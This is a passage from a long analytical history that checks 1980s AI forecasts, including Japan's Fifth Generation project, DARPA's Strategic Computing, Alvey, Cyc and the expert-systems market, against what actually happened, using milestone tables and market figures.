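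| Ten million transistors on a processor chip | 384,000 on the processor chip of one of the 256-processor machines | Missed |
| Question answering with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | Working software for managing knowledge bases, but the evaluators gave no count of words or rules | Unclear |
| Translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy | Removed from the practical goals before launch | Dropped |
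| Dictation with 10,000 words | Probably removed along with most pattern recognition | Probably dropped |
| A store of 100,000 images, with retrieval in 0.1 seconds | Probably removed along with most pattern recognition | Probably dropped |
| Go at amateur grade 1 | No program in the world played this well | Missed |

ICOT appears to have calculated the full machine's speed from that of one processor rather than measuring it. *Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's notes for the 1992 demonstrations, reports 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for one processor and "thus" about 250 million for a full machine with 512. The test program, which joined two lists, was also about as easy as logic programs get. But even at the slowest of those speeds, 512 processors would make 154 million steps per second, so the conclusion that the project met its speed target still holds unless a lot of speed was lost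 in coordinating them.

ICOT counted processors more generously. *Achievements of the FGCS Project* reports the most powerful symbol processing in the world, "using about 1,000 processors in total", but the plan was for a thousand in one prototype.

The committee's forecasts for translation and dictation did eventually come true, but long after 1992. People outside the project met the targets with programs that learned from examples and were not based on logic programming.

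### What it cost

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Furukawa's figures by stage add up to almost the same total: about ¥8 billion for the first three years, ¥22 billion for the next four, ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and ¥3.6 billion for 1992, a year MITI added for evaluation and improvements. ICOT started with about 40 researchers on loan from industry, and Michard (1992) counted about 200 by the end, including foreign visitors.

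Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) reported a government commitment of $450 million. At the 1983 rate of about ¥240 to the dollar, that would be about ¥108 billion, twice what the government spent. The commitment and the spending look similar in dollars mostly because Ishikawa converts the spending at ¥130 to the dollar. If Time's figure was right, a smaller budget may partly explain why the project fell short of its vision, although nothing suggests that another ¥50 billion would have produced good machine translation in 1992.

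### Why the special machines didn't catch on

In 1982 it was reasonable to expect that logic programs would run much better on processors designed for them, but designing such a processor takes years, and ordinary ones keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a special design runs logic programs five times as fast as the ordinary processors on sale when work on it begins, but takes five years to finish. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, they will be 5.7 times as fast by then, and cheaper than the special design because millions of people buy them.

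Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States had installed ICOT workstations there and written programs in KL1. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, he asked whether knowledge-based systems performed better on special hardware than on general-purpose hardware, and whether the new systems were so much easier to use that people would switch to them immediately. He answered "NO" to both questions.

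In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundström saw a clear shift, starting in 1985, from dedicated to general-purpose hardware, and thought ICOT had not been flexible enough to respond. They suggested that it could have set standards for adding a few features to ordinary processors, which might have been valuable to industry.

The special hardware also limited the software's use. Anyone who wanted to run ICOT's larger programs needed one of its machines, which had taken a decade to develop, and Shapiro reported general agreement among the 1992 evaluators that this had reduced the software's impact. MITI then started giving the software away, and ICOT's last project, a two-year follow-on that began in 1993, moved KL1 to ordinary computers running the Unix operating system. Its main product, KLIC, translated KL1 into the common language C.

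### The evaluators and their interests

On 3 June 1992, ICOT held a workshop at a Tokyo hotel to evaluate the project. Fuchi chaired it, and the panel was hardly neutral. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* describes a closed meeting for overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project", along with Japanese evaluators and representatives of the participating organisations. Uchida and Fuchi confirm in *Preface* that they asked for presentations from foreign researchers who had collaborated with ICOT.

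Some of the guests were open about their sympathy for the project. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) conceded that readers might consider his judgment biased, then asked what was wrong with sharing similar visions in science. Overbeek wrote in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that he had admired the project's vision for years. Shapiro, whose earlier language had influenced KL1, compared the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" that wanted MITI to keep ICOT open. He then joined the effort, proposing that ICOT give about fifty outside research groups ¥10 million a year each to use its software.

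Three other evaluators had ties to institutes that Bibel listed as direct consequences of the Japanese project. Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström worked at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, and Hervé Gallaire had worked at a European industry research centre in Munich. All three had reason to be grateful to ICOT, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

Bibel, Shapiro, Haridi and Sundström agreed that the technology worked. Bibel called the project an "outstanding success" and thought it had achieved all its core milestones, including 100 million inferences per second. He was particularly impressed that programs often ran almost *n* times as fast on *n* processors, since this isn't guaranteed for such irregular problems. Shapiro also thought ICOT had reached its technological goals. Haridi and Sundström considered the project "very valuable" and thought it had made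 solid progress in parallel processing.

Bibel's larger claim, that logic makes software production faster "by orders of magnitude", has much less support. He based it on how much code ICOT had written in about two and a half years. But nobody had given a similar team the same programs to write in another language, so there was nothing to compare ICOT's output with.

Even the project's supporters were disappointed by its practical usefulness. Bibel wrote that an economist would have to judge it a total failure because its economic impact was "probably close to zero". He thought this was the wrong test for basic research, however, and expected the impact to become enormous in the long run. Shapiro had hoped that by 1992 the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well under way, but neither had happened. He attributed this to ICOT's researchers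 inventing their own applications instead of working with people who needed them.

Gallaire's *Report on FGCS Project* was the most critical. He had never believed that ICOT could achieve significant parts of the grand plan, but he had expected some real use of the technology by the end. He found little, and was disappointed that the Japanese manufacturers who had supplied staff and built the machines didn't seem to be using the technology in their own products.

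Opinions differed on whether ICOT should have changed course. Bibel praised the project for keeping its long-range goals unchanged for so long, and Gallaire thought it wise to stick to one approach. Haridi and Sundström saw this constancy as rigidity and called a fixed project period extremely "counter-creative". Stevens thought mid-course corrections were good. Both sides have a point. ICOT couldn't have built a complete system from processors to applications if it had kept changing languages, and the language did work. The case for persisting with special processors after 1985 is much weaker, since KL1 could have run on ordinary ones.

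Stevens also noticed that nobody was sure whether the project had been basic research, in which case a negative result was a legitimate finding, or had been meant to lead to products, in which case the lack of products was a failure. He thought many people in the West had judged it by its lack of products without knowing what the Japanese had intended.

### The press verdict and Fuchi's defence

Two days after the workshop, the *New York Times* ran a story headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The story described the project as "fizzling to a close" after failing to meet many of its goals or to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. According to the newspaper, the project's path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since changed direction and Japan had not.

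Fuchi complained that critics had called the project too reckless ten years earlier and were now attacking it for failing to achieve "such grand goals". According to KubeDojo, he also said that the 1981 conference and early press reports had created the exaggerated impression that the project would achieve human-level translation and reasoning within ten years, and that this had never been the working plan.

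He was right about ICOT, but the defence is too generous to the committee. The translation system with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy came from the official programme, not from reporters, and the programme gave it a number and a budget comparison. Bibel said that the first report included a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons" and that the public mistook it for the final targets. If so, the public was mistaken because it believed an official document. On balance, ICOT met most of its working target, but the committee's forecasts for language and speech were badly wrong about timing.

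### Did Japan come to dominate through knowledge processing?

The Fifth Generation project did not meet its targets. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's first claim was also wrong, because knowledge engineering did not dominate computing by the 1990s. At the end of that decade, most of the world's personal computers ran an American operating system on American-designed processors, and hand-written expert rules were a small part of what they did. Even within the project's circle, Stevens, an ICOT collaborator, thought in 1992 that the world would probably not adopt knowledge-based systems as a major alternative to the software methods then coming into use.

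The warning to America is harder to score because it was conditional, and the United States, Britain and other European countries did start large programmes, partly in response to Japan. The book could have helped prevent what it predicted only if the Japanese project would otherwise have given Japan a decisive lead. ICOT's technology was not going to win the computer market whatever America did, since Japanese companies had the results first, helped to build the machines and still found little use for them.

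McCarthy's review was much more accurate. Within about a year and a half of the project's start, he made two predictions that both turned out to be right. He called parallel machines based on logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that this part would succeed. But he doubted that the project would make knowledge central to computing within ten years, because some of the goals needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. On a visit to ICOT, he had asked who was working on common sense, his own specialty, and learned that no one was.

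### How it looks now

Later assessments are kinder to the research but leave the commercial verdict unchanged. KubeDojo describes the project as a coherent research bet that frightened competitors far more than its actual scope warranted, and the "Japanese threat" as mainly a Western story. This interpretation seems right, though it relies heavily on ICOT's own papers and Fuchi's recollections, which naturally favour the narrower account of his aims.

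The most lasting benefit was probably to researchers. Bibel wrote that hundreds of young Japanese researchers had learned the state of the art through ICOT and had joined an international community that used to take little notice of Japan. Stevens answered "ABSOLUTELY YES" to the question of whether the project had raised Japan's visibility in computer science. The committee had wanted this too, although it had not set a numerical target for it.

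The technical forecasts that ICOT's supporters made at the end have done less well. Furukawa expected that by 2000 a large cabinet would hold 500 to 1,000 processors and make a billion inferences per second, but ICOT closed in March 1995 without building such a machine. Bibel was convinced that trouble with conventional software would eventually persuade other computer scientists to use logic. He gave no date, and in 2026 programmers still write very little mainstream software in logic languages.

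ICOT was right about parallel hardware, but too early. Single processors kept getting faster through the 1990s, so most buyers didn't need parallel machines. When heat limited further speed gains in the mid-2000s, manufacturers started putting several processors on each chip, and developers now train AI systems on thousands of chips at once. Those chips are specialised, much as Bibel expected, but for the arithmetic of neural networks, which learn from examples, rather than for logical inference.

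## Did the Strategic Computing, Alvey and Cyc projects meet their targets?

In 1983, two years after Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, the US agency DARPA published its own ten-year plan for intelligent machines, and Britain started a national programme called Alvey. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge that expert systems lacked.

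DARPA's Strategic Computing programme met several of its early milestones and abandoned some later ones. Alvey did useful research but didn't revive Britain's computer industry. Cyc grew much larger than Lenat first thought necessary and still couldn't learn mainly by reading.

### What DARPA planned

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) was a plan for machines that could see, reason and understand speech, with three military applications. An autonomous land vehicle would scout enemy territory. A "pilot's associate" would take over routine work in a fighter cockpit and warn of trouble. A battle-management system would help naval commanders guess an enemy's intentions and compare possible responses. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years.

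The main history of the programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book and then stopped funding it. The historians never got full access to the agency's records, so their account, though independent, has gaps.

Strategic Computing's leaders never resolved a disagreement about how to direct its research. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought that demanding applications would "pull" the research along. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme and ran DARPA's computing office, thought research was too unpredictable for this. He wanted to build general technology first and see what it made possible.

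DARPA estimated the vehicle's computing needs by scaling up from laboratory experiments. To drive at up to 60 km/h, it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million. The computers also had to take up no more than 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

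The vehicle's schedule was more optimistic than the experts' forecasts. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, asked leading vision researchers for a reasonable timetable and then, he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". When they objected, he accepted a compromise that he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

### Milestones and results

The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists the vehicle's targets by year. For the other two applications, the table uses the goals and dates DARPA set for the speech and language software they needed. Those dates are fiscal years, which end in September.

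| Application | Target | Due | What the contractors showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | Follow a road at up to 10 km/h | 1985 | Passed a November 1985 test that required 10 km/h on straight road | Right |
| Land vehicle | Avoid fixed obstacles on a road | 1986 | Steered around plastic bins at up to 8 km/h in 1987 | Late |
| Land vehicle | Cross open country at up to 5 km/h | 1987 | 3.5 to 5 km/h, completing about 75% of runs | Right, on chosen routes |
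| Land vehicle | Cross open country at up to 10 km/h | 1989 | DARPA had cancelled the project in 1988 | Missed |
| Land vehicle | Follow a road at up to 80 km/h | 1990 | A top speed of 20 km/h in 1987 | Missed by this vehicle |
| Pilot's associate | Recognise 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise | 1989 | A 200-word system in F-16 fighters, for pilots to test, by 1987 | Right on vocabulary |
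| Battle management | Answer typed commands and queries in English | 1986 | A system with a 5,000-word vocabulary in August 1986 | Right |
| Battle management | Understand paragraph-length intelligence reports about air threats | 1988 | A program that processed naval reports of faulty air compressors in 1986 | Partly right |

This record is better than the programme's reputation suggests, but the vehicle passed its tests using narrow techniques. In the first demonstration, in May 1985, it covered about a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, and DARPA's rules let it drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance. Its software searched a camera image for the edges of the road, calculated the centre line and steered along it.

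Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and low autumn sunlight reflecting off pebbles all caused errors in this software. Engineers at Martin Marietta, the main contractor, had expected to find one program that would work on any road, but their first program sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second treated the ground as flat and failed on hills, and the third handled hills but failed on curves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who had their own smaller vehicle, had to mark the edges of a park road with masking tape because their camera system sometimes misidentified tree trunks as roads.

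In August 1987 the land vehicle became the first to drive itself across country using its own sensors. It steered around bushes, gullies and rocks at about half the speed of a person driving a pickup truck over the same course. But the National Research Council notes that the organisers had picked routes free of obstacles too small for the sensors to detect. The vehicle would probably have performed worse on unfamiliar ground.

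Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN system also passed the 80 km/h target, driving on roads at more than that speed by 1991, soon after the deadline. The delay ratio is 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.1. ALVINN steered with a neural network trained on examples of a person driving, so nobody had to tune it by hand for each kind of road. A German team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had already reached 100 km/h on the autobahn, though its system did not try to detect obstacles.

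DARPA's planners deserve some credit for that date, but they were wrong about how it would happen. They expected expert systems and much faster computers to solve the problem, and Roland and Shiman write that the programme discounted neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, the computers in such vehicles ran at about 100 million instructions per second, at most a hundredth of what the planners thought vision would need.

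### The pilot's associate and the battle-management system

The pilot's associate was supposed to combine five expert systems, for jobs such as planning the mission and watching for faults in the aircraft. Getting each system to work did not guarantee that they would work together, and they all had to keep up with a fighter in combat. DARPA and the air force hired two competing teams in 1986. At a demonstration in March 1988, one team did poorly. The other, led by Lockheed, did so well that Captain Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, called it "the pinnacle of the program".

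DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and produce something it could put in an existing aircraft. Lockheed's engineers switched to more conservative software to get the speed they needed. Officials called the final demonstration in June 1992 an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the project had failed and that the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

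Battle management went better, mainly because the navy wanted it and helped design it. Developers installed an early version of one expert system, FRESH, at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii in June 1986. It monitored which ships were ready for duty and suggested how to reassign them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours, and the navy was using it routinely.

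The navy had planned five expert systems for the headquarters. Work on the second began almost a year late, and the other three were delayed until 1988. A separate system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* was useful for assessing threats but too slow to keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance, so they tested it on invented data and guessed what the real data looked like. Roland and Shiman conclude that battle management succeeded because it gave the navy two useful expert systems. It was a partial success by the standard of the 1983 plan, which described one system that would forecast events, propose responses, simulate them and learn from the results.

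### Why DARPA retreated

The schedule undermined Cooper's idea of using applications to drive research. The vehicle was supposed to run software from university laboratories, but Martin Marietta got its contract in August 1984 and MIT didn't get one for vision research until a year later, after the first demonstration. Three other research groups joined in 1986. Martin Marietta's engineers had to prepare for frequent public demonstrations, so they bought existing technology and avoided anything that might fail in front of the press.

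A 1985 law to reduce the federal deficit then led to cuts throughout DARPA. The part of the programme that developed parallel computers received $24 million for 1986, rather than the $40 million its manager had hoped for. As a result, the vehicle and battle-management teams didn't get some of the machines they had been counting on.

In November 1987, the day after the vehicle's most successful road demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers visited the test site near Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but said the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers wanted to use. It cancelled the project in April 1988. The army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white.

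Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that same November, had deeper doubts. He thought AI was possible in principle but needed new ideas, which money alone couldn't produce. He compared the programme to trying to row to the moon, which would need a different approach, not more rowers. After Carnegie Mellon's researchers spent half an hour describing three years of progress, he told them he saw no improvement because he "didn't see any new ideas". He cut funding for expert-systems research from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990 and favoured parallel computers, which were advancing quickly.

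Schwartz was harsh on work that had met many of its goals, including Carnegie Mellon's speech recognition, though he raised that project's budget. But he was right that the existing methods didn't extend well to harder problems. ALVINN's success with a neural network supports his view that the field needed different methods, and he had started to fund neural network research himself.

Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 without a public assessment. DARPA had stopped publishing annual reports on it after 1988. Officials drafted a plan for a second phase in 1989, but the agency never released it. By then DARPA had moved its attention to high-performance computing for science. Roland and Shiman argue that Congress should require a review after any project on this scale.

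### What lasted

Speech and language research produced some of the clearest technical successes. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system with a 1,000-word vocabulary that recognised continuous speech from any speaker with 95% accuracy, although not yet in real time. DARPA's goal for 1988 had been a 1,000-word system that adapted to each speaker. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* points out that the planners set many of the speech targets with the three applications in mind, so Cooper's "pull" may have worked here.

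A later planning program, DART, helped the US military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Some people claim that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without a calculation, so it is best treated as an anecdote. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees, which is better evidence of a lasting benefit. The programme also showed that massively parallel computers could do practical work, though the maker of its best-known machine, the Connection Machine, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

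The historians say DARPA couldn't connect the parts into a system, the larger failure, because it was trying to plan around inventions that didn't exist yet. The essayist Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, puts more weight on timing and suggests that many of the goals came too early for any management to achieve. The land vehicle supports both views. Better coordination would have got newer software onto it sooner, but in 1987 nobody had software that could drive reliably in ordinary conditions.

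### Alvey and MCC

The Alvey programme ran for five years with a budget of about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. It covered chips, software engineering, expert systems and how people interact with computers. The committee behind the programme predicted, above all, that Britain's information technology industry would become more competitive if companies and universities did research together.

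The government commissioned research groups at Sussex and Manchester universities to evaluate Alvey, and they reported in 1991. They found that the programme had done well at its research and had taught companies and universities to work together. But the industry's competitive position had not improved as the committee had hoped. Five years of research was never likely to achieve that on its own, so the economic forecast was wrong even though the programme was reasonably well run.

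American companies tried something similar without much government money. In the early 1980s, partly in response to Japan, a group of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint laboratory in Austin, Texas. Its founders expected members to turn its long-term research into products, but this proved much harder than they had thought, and MCC closed in the early 2000s. Roland and Shiman credit MCC, along with many other programmes and companies, with widening America's lead over Japan in AI and software during the 1980s, but their evidence doesn't show how much MCC contributed. MCC's most famous project was Cyc.

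### What Lenat expected from Cyc

Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they contained no knowledge outside their specialty. A medical program like MYCIN had no rule about who can become pregnant, because no doctor would think of mentioning it. Cyc was supposed to contain everything that people leave unsaid.

He also thought that common sense was necessary for learning. Suppose a story says that Maria put a cake in the oven, fell asleep and woke to the smell of smoke. A reader concludes that the cake has burned, although the story never mentions it. A program without the relevant knowledge about ovens, sleep and smoke can't draw this conclusion, so it learns very little from the text. Lenat's plan therefore had three stages:

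1. People would enter common-sense knowledge by hand, as statements in formal logic.
2. Once Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text, it would learn mainly by reading, with people helping when it got stuck.
3. Cyc would eventually go beyond what people had written and make discoveries through its own experiments.

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the essayist Yuxi Liu, who describes the first stage as priming a "knowledge pump". Lenat allowed about ten years for this stage, so Cyc was due to switch to reading in the mid-1990s. In 1986 he estimated that completing Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1990 he and his colleagues were aiming for around 100 million axioms, the basic statements from which Cyc reasons.

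### What existed in 1995 and 2023

| | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's estimate in 1986 | 250,000 rules | 350 person-years |
| Cyc in 1995 | About 1 million axioms entered by hand, covering 100,000 concepts | About 100 person-years |
| Cyc around Lenat's death in 2023 | 25 to 30 million rules or assertions | About 2,000 person-years |

The 1995 figures are from Lenat's progress report *CYC* (1995). Cyc had also inferred and stored millions of further statements. The 2023 figures are from Liu (30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million) and Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* (25 million rules).

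On these numbers, Lenat was too pessimistic about how quickly people could enter knowledge. His 1986 estimate implies about 700 rules per person-year, but by 1995 the team had averaged about 10,000 axioms per person-year. However, he underestimated how much knowledge Cyc would need. In 1995 it had four times as many statements as he had first thought necessary, produced with less than a third of the effort he had estimated, and people were still entering them by hand.

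The comparison is rough because rules and axioms aren't quite the same, and because the number of statements, such as Cyc's 30 million, is a poor measure of knowledge. Suppose Cyc contains 10,000 kinds of animal and plant. It would take almost 50 million statements, one for each pair, to say that no mouse is a moose, no moose is an oak and so on. One general rule can replace them all: if Cyc has no information that one kind includes the other, nothing belongs to both. A knowledge base can therefore become more capable while getting smaller.

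The forecast about reading is easier to score, and it counts as wrong. Cyc had still not made the switch when Lenat died on 31 August 2023, 39 years after the project began. By then the delay ratio was at least 39 ÷ 10 = 3.9.

### Lenat's defence and his critics

Cyc did find paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was selling access to Cyc. The Cleveland Clinic was using it to help find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and Cyc was meant to show the reasoning behind each match. But the clinic's developers first had to add medical knowledge and a new interface, much as the buyer of an expert-system shell would have done in the 1980s.

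Liu concludes in *Cyc* that the project failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and may never do so. He finds no evidence that it has general intelligence, and he says the secrecy and insularity of Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to continue the work, made matters worse. The scientist and software entrepreneur Wolfram (2023) had trouble getting access even though he was sympathetic to the project. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, he calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

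In Lenat's defence, he may have known he was taking a long shot. *Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023), a notice of his death, quotes him as saying that anyone who gets "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" should take it. If those were the odds he gave Cyc, its failure doesn't show that he was badly calibrated, and the attempt may have been worth $200 million. But Liu describes repeated predictions that a breakthrough was imminent, which are hard to reconcile with odds that low.

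Lenat also defended Cyc on technical grounds. He acknowledged the rise of machine learning but thought that explicit logic gave a more nuanced understanding of the world, and he hoped for a hybrid in which Cyc and large language models would make up for each other's weaknesses. The idea is reasonable, since a system like Cyc can show which statements led to its answer and language models still produce confident-sounding errors. But it is a much smaller claim than his original one, that a machine needed a large stock of hand-written common sense before it could learn much from text. By 2023, language models had learned a great deal from text without one.

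## Did the expert-systems market grow as forecast?

The market for expert systems grew in the second half of the 1980s, but more slowly than most analysts had forecast. The most detailed forecast for expert-system building tools was about twice the actual figure, while forecasts for AI as a whole were up to thirty times the actual figure.

### What analysts forecast

INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) gives figures for customers' spending on AI software and services, by year and sector. The figures exclude specialised hardware, robots and vision systems. INPUT, a market research firm, wrote the report for companies that sold software and services. It didn't specify a country, but almost all the vendors and customers it described were American.

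| Sector | 1985 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system applications | $55 million | $300 million | $455 million |
| Expert-system generators and AI languages | $20 million | $170 million | $230 million |
| Natural-language systems | $40 million | $180 million | $200 million |
| Total | $115 million | $650 million | $885 million |

"Generators" were tools for building expert systems, including shells. Natural-language systems let people question a database in ordinary English.

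INPUT asked vendors in interviews how fast they expected their revenue to grow, so its forecast probably reflected some of their optimism. INPUT told readers to assume the forecast was accurate to within 10%, a margin far too narrow for a market that had barely started.

The same firm was much more cautious when it wrote for buyers. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) warned that there were few practical applications, that expert systems needed too much maintenance and that most of the excitement came from the media rather than users. It predicted that people would overrate the technology and then undervalue it, as they had with earlier kinds of software. The two reports could both be right, since companies can spend a lot on products that disappoint them, but the warnings to buyers also gave vendors good reasons to doubt the sales forecast.

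INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986) forecast that sales in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany would grow from $80 million in 1986 to $750 million in 1991, though its summary gave the 1991 figure as more than $800 million. Development software would make up only $120 million of the 1991 total, and INPUT expected most of the rest to come from consultancy and custom development. It also expected AI products to merge into ordinary computing, so that the separate AI market would break up within five years, which would make it hard to say in 1991 which sales belonged in the total.

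Other forecasts were much higher. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), an MIT thesis on AI companies, reports 1986 forecasts for the 1990 AI market that ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Actual revenue was around $400 million, according to a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* article cited in the thesis. The lowest and highest forecasts were five and thirty times actual revenue, if they covered the same products as the revenue figure. Arthur D. Little was one of the larger firms that built expert systems for clients, so it stood to gain from a high forecast.

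In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) mentions a predicted $4 billion market that proved "smaller by an order of magnitude", but he doesn't name the forecaster in his abstract. One-tenth of $4 billion is $400 million, the same as Phillips's figure, so both may have used the *Wall Street Journal* article, though this is a guess. Without a forecaster, a date or a definition of the market, the $4 billion forecast can't be scored properly. It is best treated as evidence of what people later remembered expecting.

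Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), analysts at the London firm Ovum, wrote in *Expert Systems: The Second Wave* that the business had been through a "terrible period". They still forecast growth of more than 30% a year "well into the 1990s", because more companies were putting working systems into use and the tools were becoming easier to combine with ordinary software.

### What the vendors earned

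The best evidence of actual sales is a newsletter edited by the consultant Paul Harmon. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimates that American tool vendors earned $104.7 million in 1989, with $80.5 million from tools and $24.2 million from consulting. Harmon called his method "less than scientific". He asked vendors for their sales, promised them anonymity, checked other sources and adjusted the numbers until they were roughly consistent. When he later got better information, he usually found that his earlier estimates had been slightly too high.

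The estimates contain several inconsistencies:

- **Mid-sized tools.** The text puts 1989 income from tools costing $2,500 to $25,000 at about $30 million, but the table has $23.5 million. The text gives $23.5 million for 1988, so someone may have entered the figures one column too late.
- **The 1990 projection.** The table projects $108.5 million from tools and $32.6 million from consulting, but gives a total of $131.1 million. The correct sum is $141.1 million, so this is probably a typing error.
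- **Consulting.** The table adds 30% to tool income for consulting, while the text recommends adding 35% to 40%.

If the text is right about mid-sized tools, vendors earned $87 million from tools in 1989, or about $113 million including consulting. This is a fairly small change. There is more uncertainty because a new Ovum report, which reached Harmon just as he was finishing, gave figures about twice his. He suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licences, which let a company make many copies for one price. His explanation is plausible, since vendors did discount heavily, but the gap between the two estimates shows that the size of the market was poorly known even after the event.

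### Comparing tools with tools

Comparing INPUT's $650 million forecast for 1989 with Harmon's $104.7 million would be unfair because INPUT's total included applications and natural-language systems, which Harmon mostly left out. INPUT's forecast for generators is much more comparable to Harmon's estimate of tool income.

| INPUT's forecast for 1989 | Estimate of what happened | Forecast ÷ outcome |
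|---|---|---|
| Generators and languages, $170 million | Tools, from Harmon's table, $80.5 million | 2.1 |
| Generators and languages, $170 million | Tools, using his text for mid-sized tools, $87 million | 2.0 |
| Generators and languages, $170 million | Tools and consulting, $104.7 million | 1.6 |
| Generators and languages, $170 million | Tools, if Ovum was right, about $161 million | 1.1 |
| All AI software and services, $650 million | Tools and consulting, $104.7 million | 6.2 |

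The same forecast could therefore look almost perfect or six times too high, depending on the comparison. The first row is the fairest comparison, but INPUT's forecast included sales of the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, and Harmon's outcome figure did not. Adding those sales to the outcome would reduce the error a little.

INPUT expected sales of generators to reach $80 million in 1987, two years after the forecast. By Harmon's figures, they reached that level in 1989, taking four years instead of two, for a delay ratio of 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Sales had still quadrupled from INPUT's starting figure of $20 million, growing about 42% a year on average. Few industries grow that fast, but INPUT had forecast about 71%.

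INPUT did worse on applications, which it expected to be the largest sector. Harmon estimated that tool vendors earned $24.2 million from expert-systems consulting in 1989 and assumed that conventional software houses earned more than $20 million. The total is about $44 million, and INPUT had forecast $300 million. The true figure was higher, because Harmon didn't count packaged applications. He also suspected that he was missing work for the military, which INPUT thought would be a major customer. But the uncounted work would have to be worth more than $100 million to bring the error down to a factor of two.

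The forecast for natural-language systems seems to have been the furthest off. INPUT forecast sales of $200 million for 1990. The leading product was Intellect, from the Artificial Intelligence Corporation (AICorp), which by December 1990 claimed about 600 installations since 1981. A mainframe copy started at $65,000, and even if every customer had paid that price, sales would have totaled only $39 million over nine years. INPUT's figure of $40 million for 1985 sales was probably too high as well, since Phillips gives AICorp's entire revenue that year as $4.5 million.

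Harmon's income figures cover only American vendors, so INPUT's European forecast can't be checked in the same way. The early signs were poor. Johnson and colleagues reported in 1988 that most of the British pioneers were losing money.

Ovum forecast that the market would grow by 30% a year from 1988 to 1993, but Harmon's figures imply that American tool income grew by only 19% in 1989. Ovum's forecast required the market to become 3.7 times as large in five years. The later history of the vendors makes this very unlikely, so the forecast was probably wrong. Ovum was more accurate about which products would sell. It picked mainframe tools as one of the two most promising categories, and Harmon estimated that income from them doubled in 1989, to $22 million. But income from mid-sized tools, most of them in Ovum's other favoured category, hardly grew if Harmon's table is right.

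### Why Lisp machines disappeared

Symbolics, founded in 1980 by people from MIT, was the largest AI company of the mid-1980s. INPUT's forecast did not cover it because it mainly sold hardware, in the form of Lisp machines. Its revenue in the year to June 1986 was $114 million, more than Harmon's estimate for all American tool vendors three years later. INPUT reported that the company considered 60% annual growth conservative. At that rate, its revenue would have reached about $467 million by mid-1989.

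Lisp machines had a technical advantage. In Lisp, each piece of data carries a tag that identifies its type, such as a number or a list, and the computer has to check the tag before using the data. Ordinary processors of the time needed extra instructions for this, but Lisp machines had circuits that checked the tags during the calculation. This made it practical to write large, complicated programs quickly and change them often.

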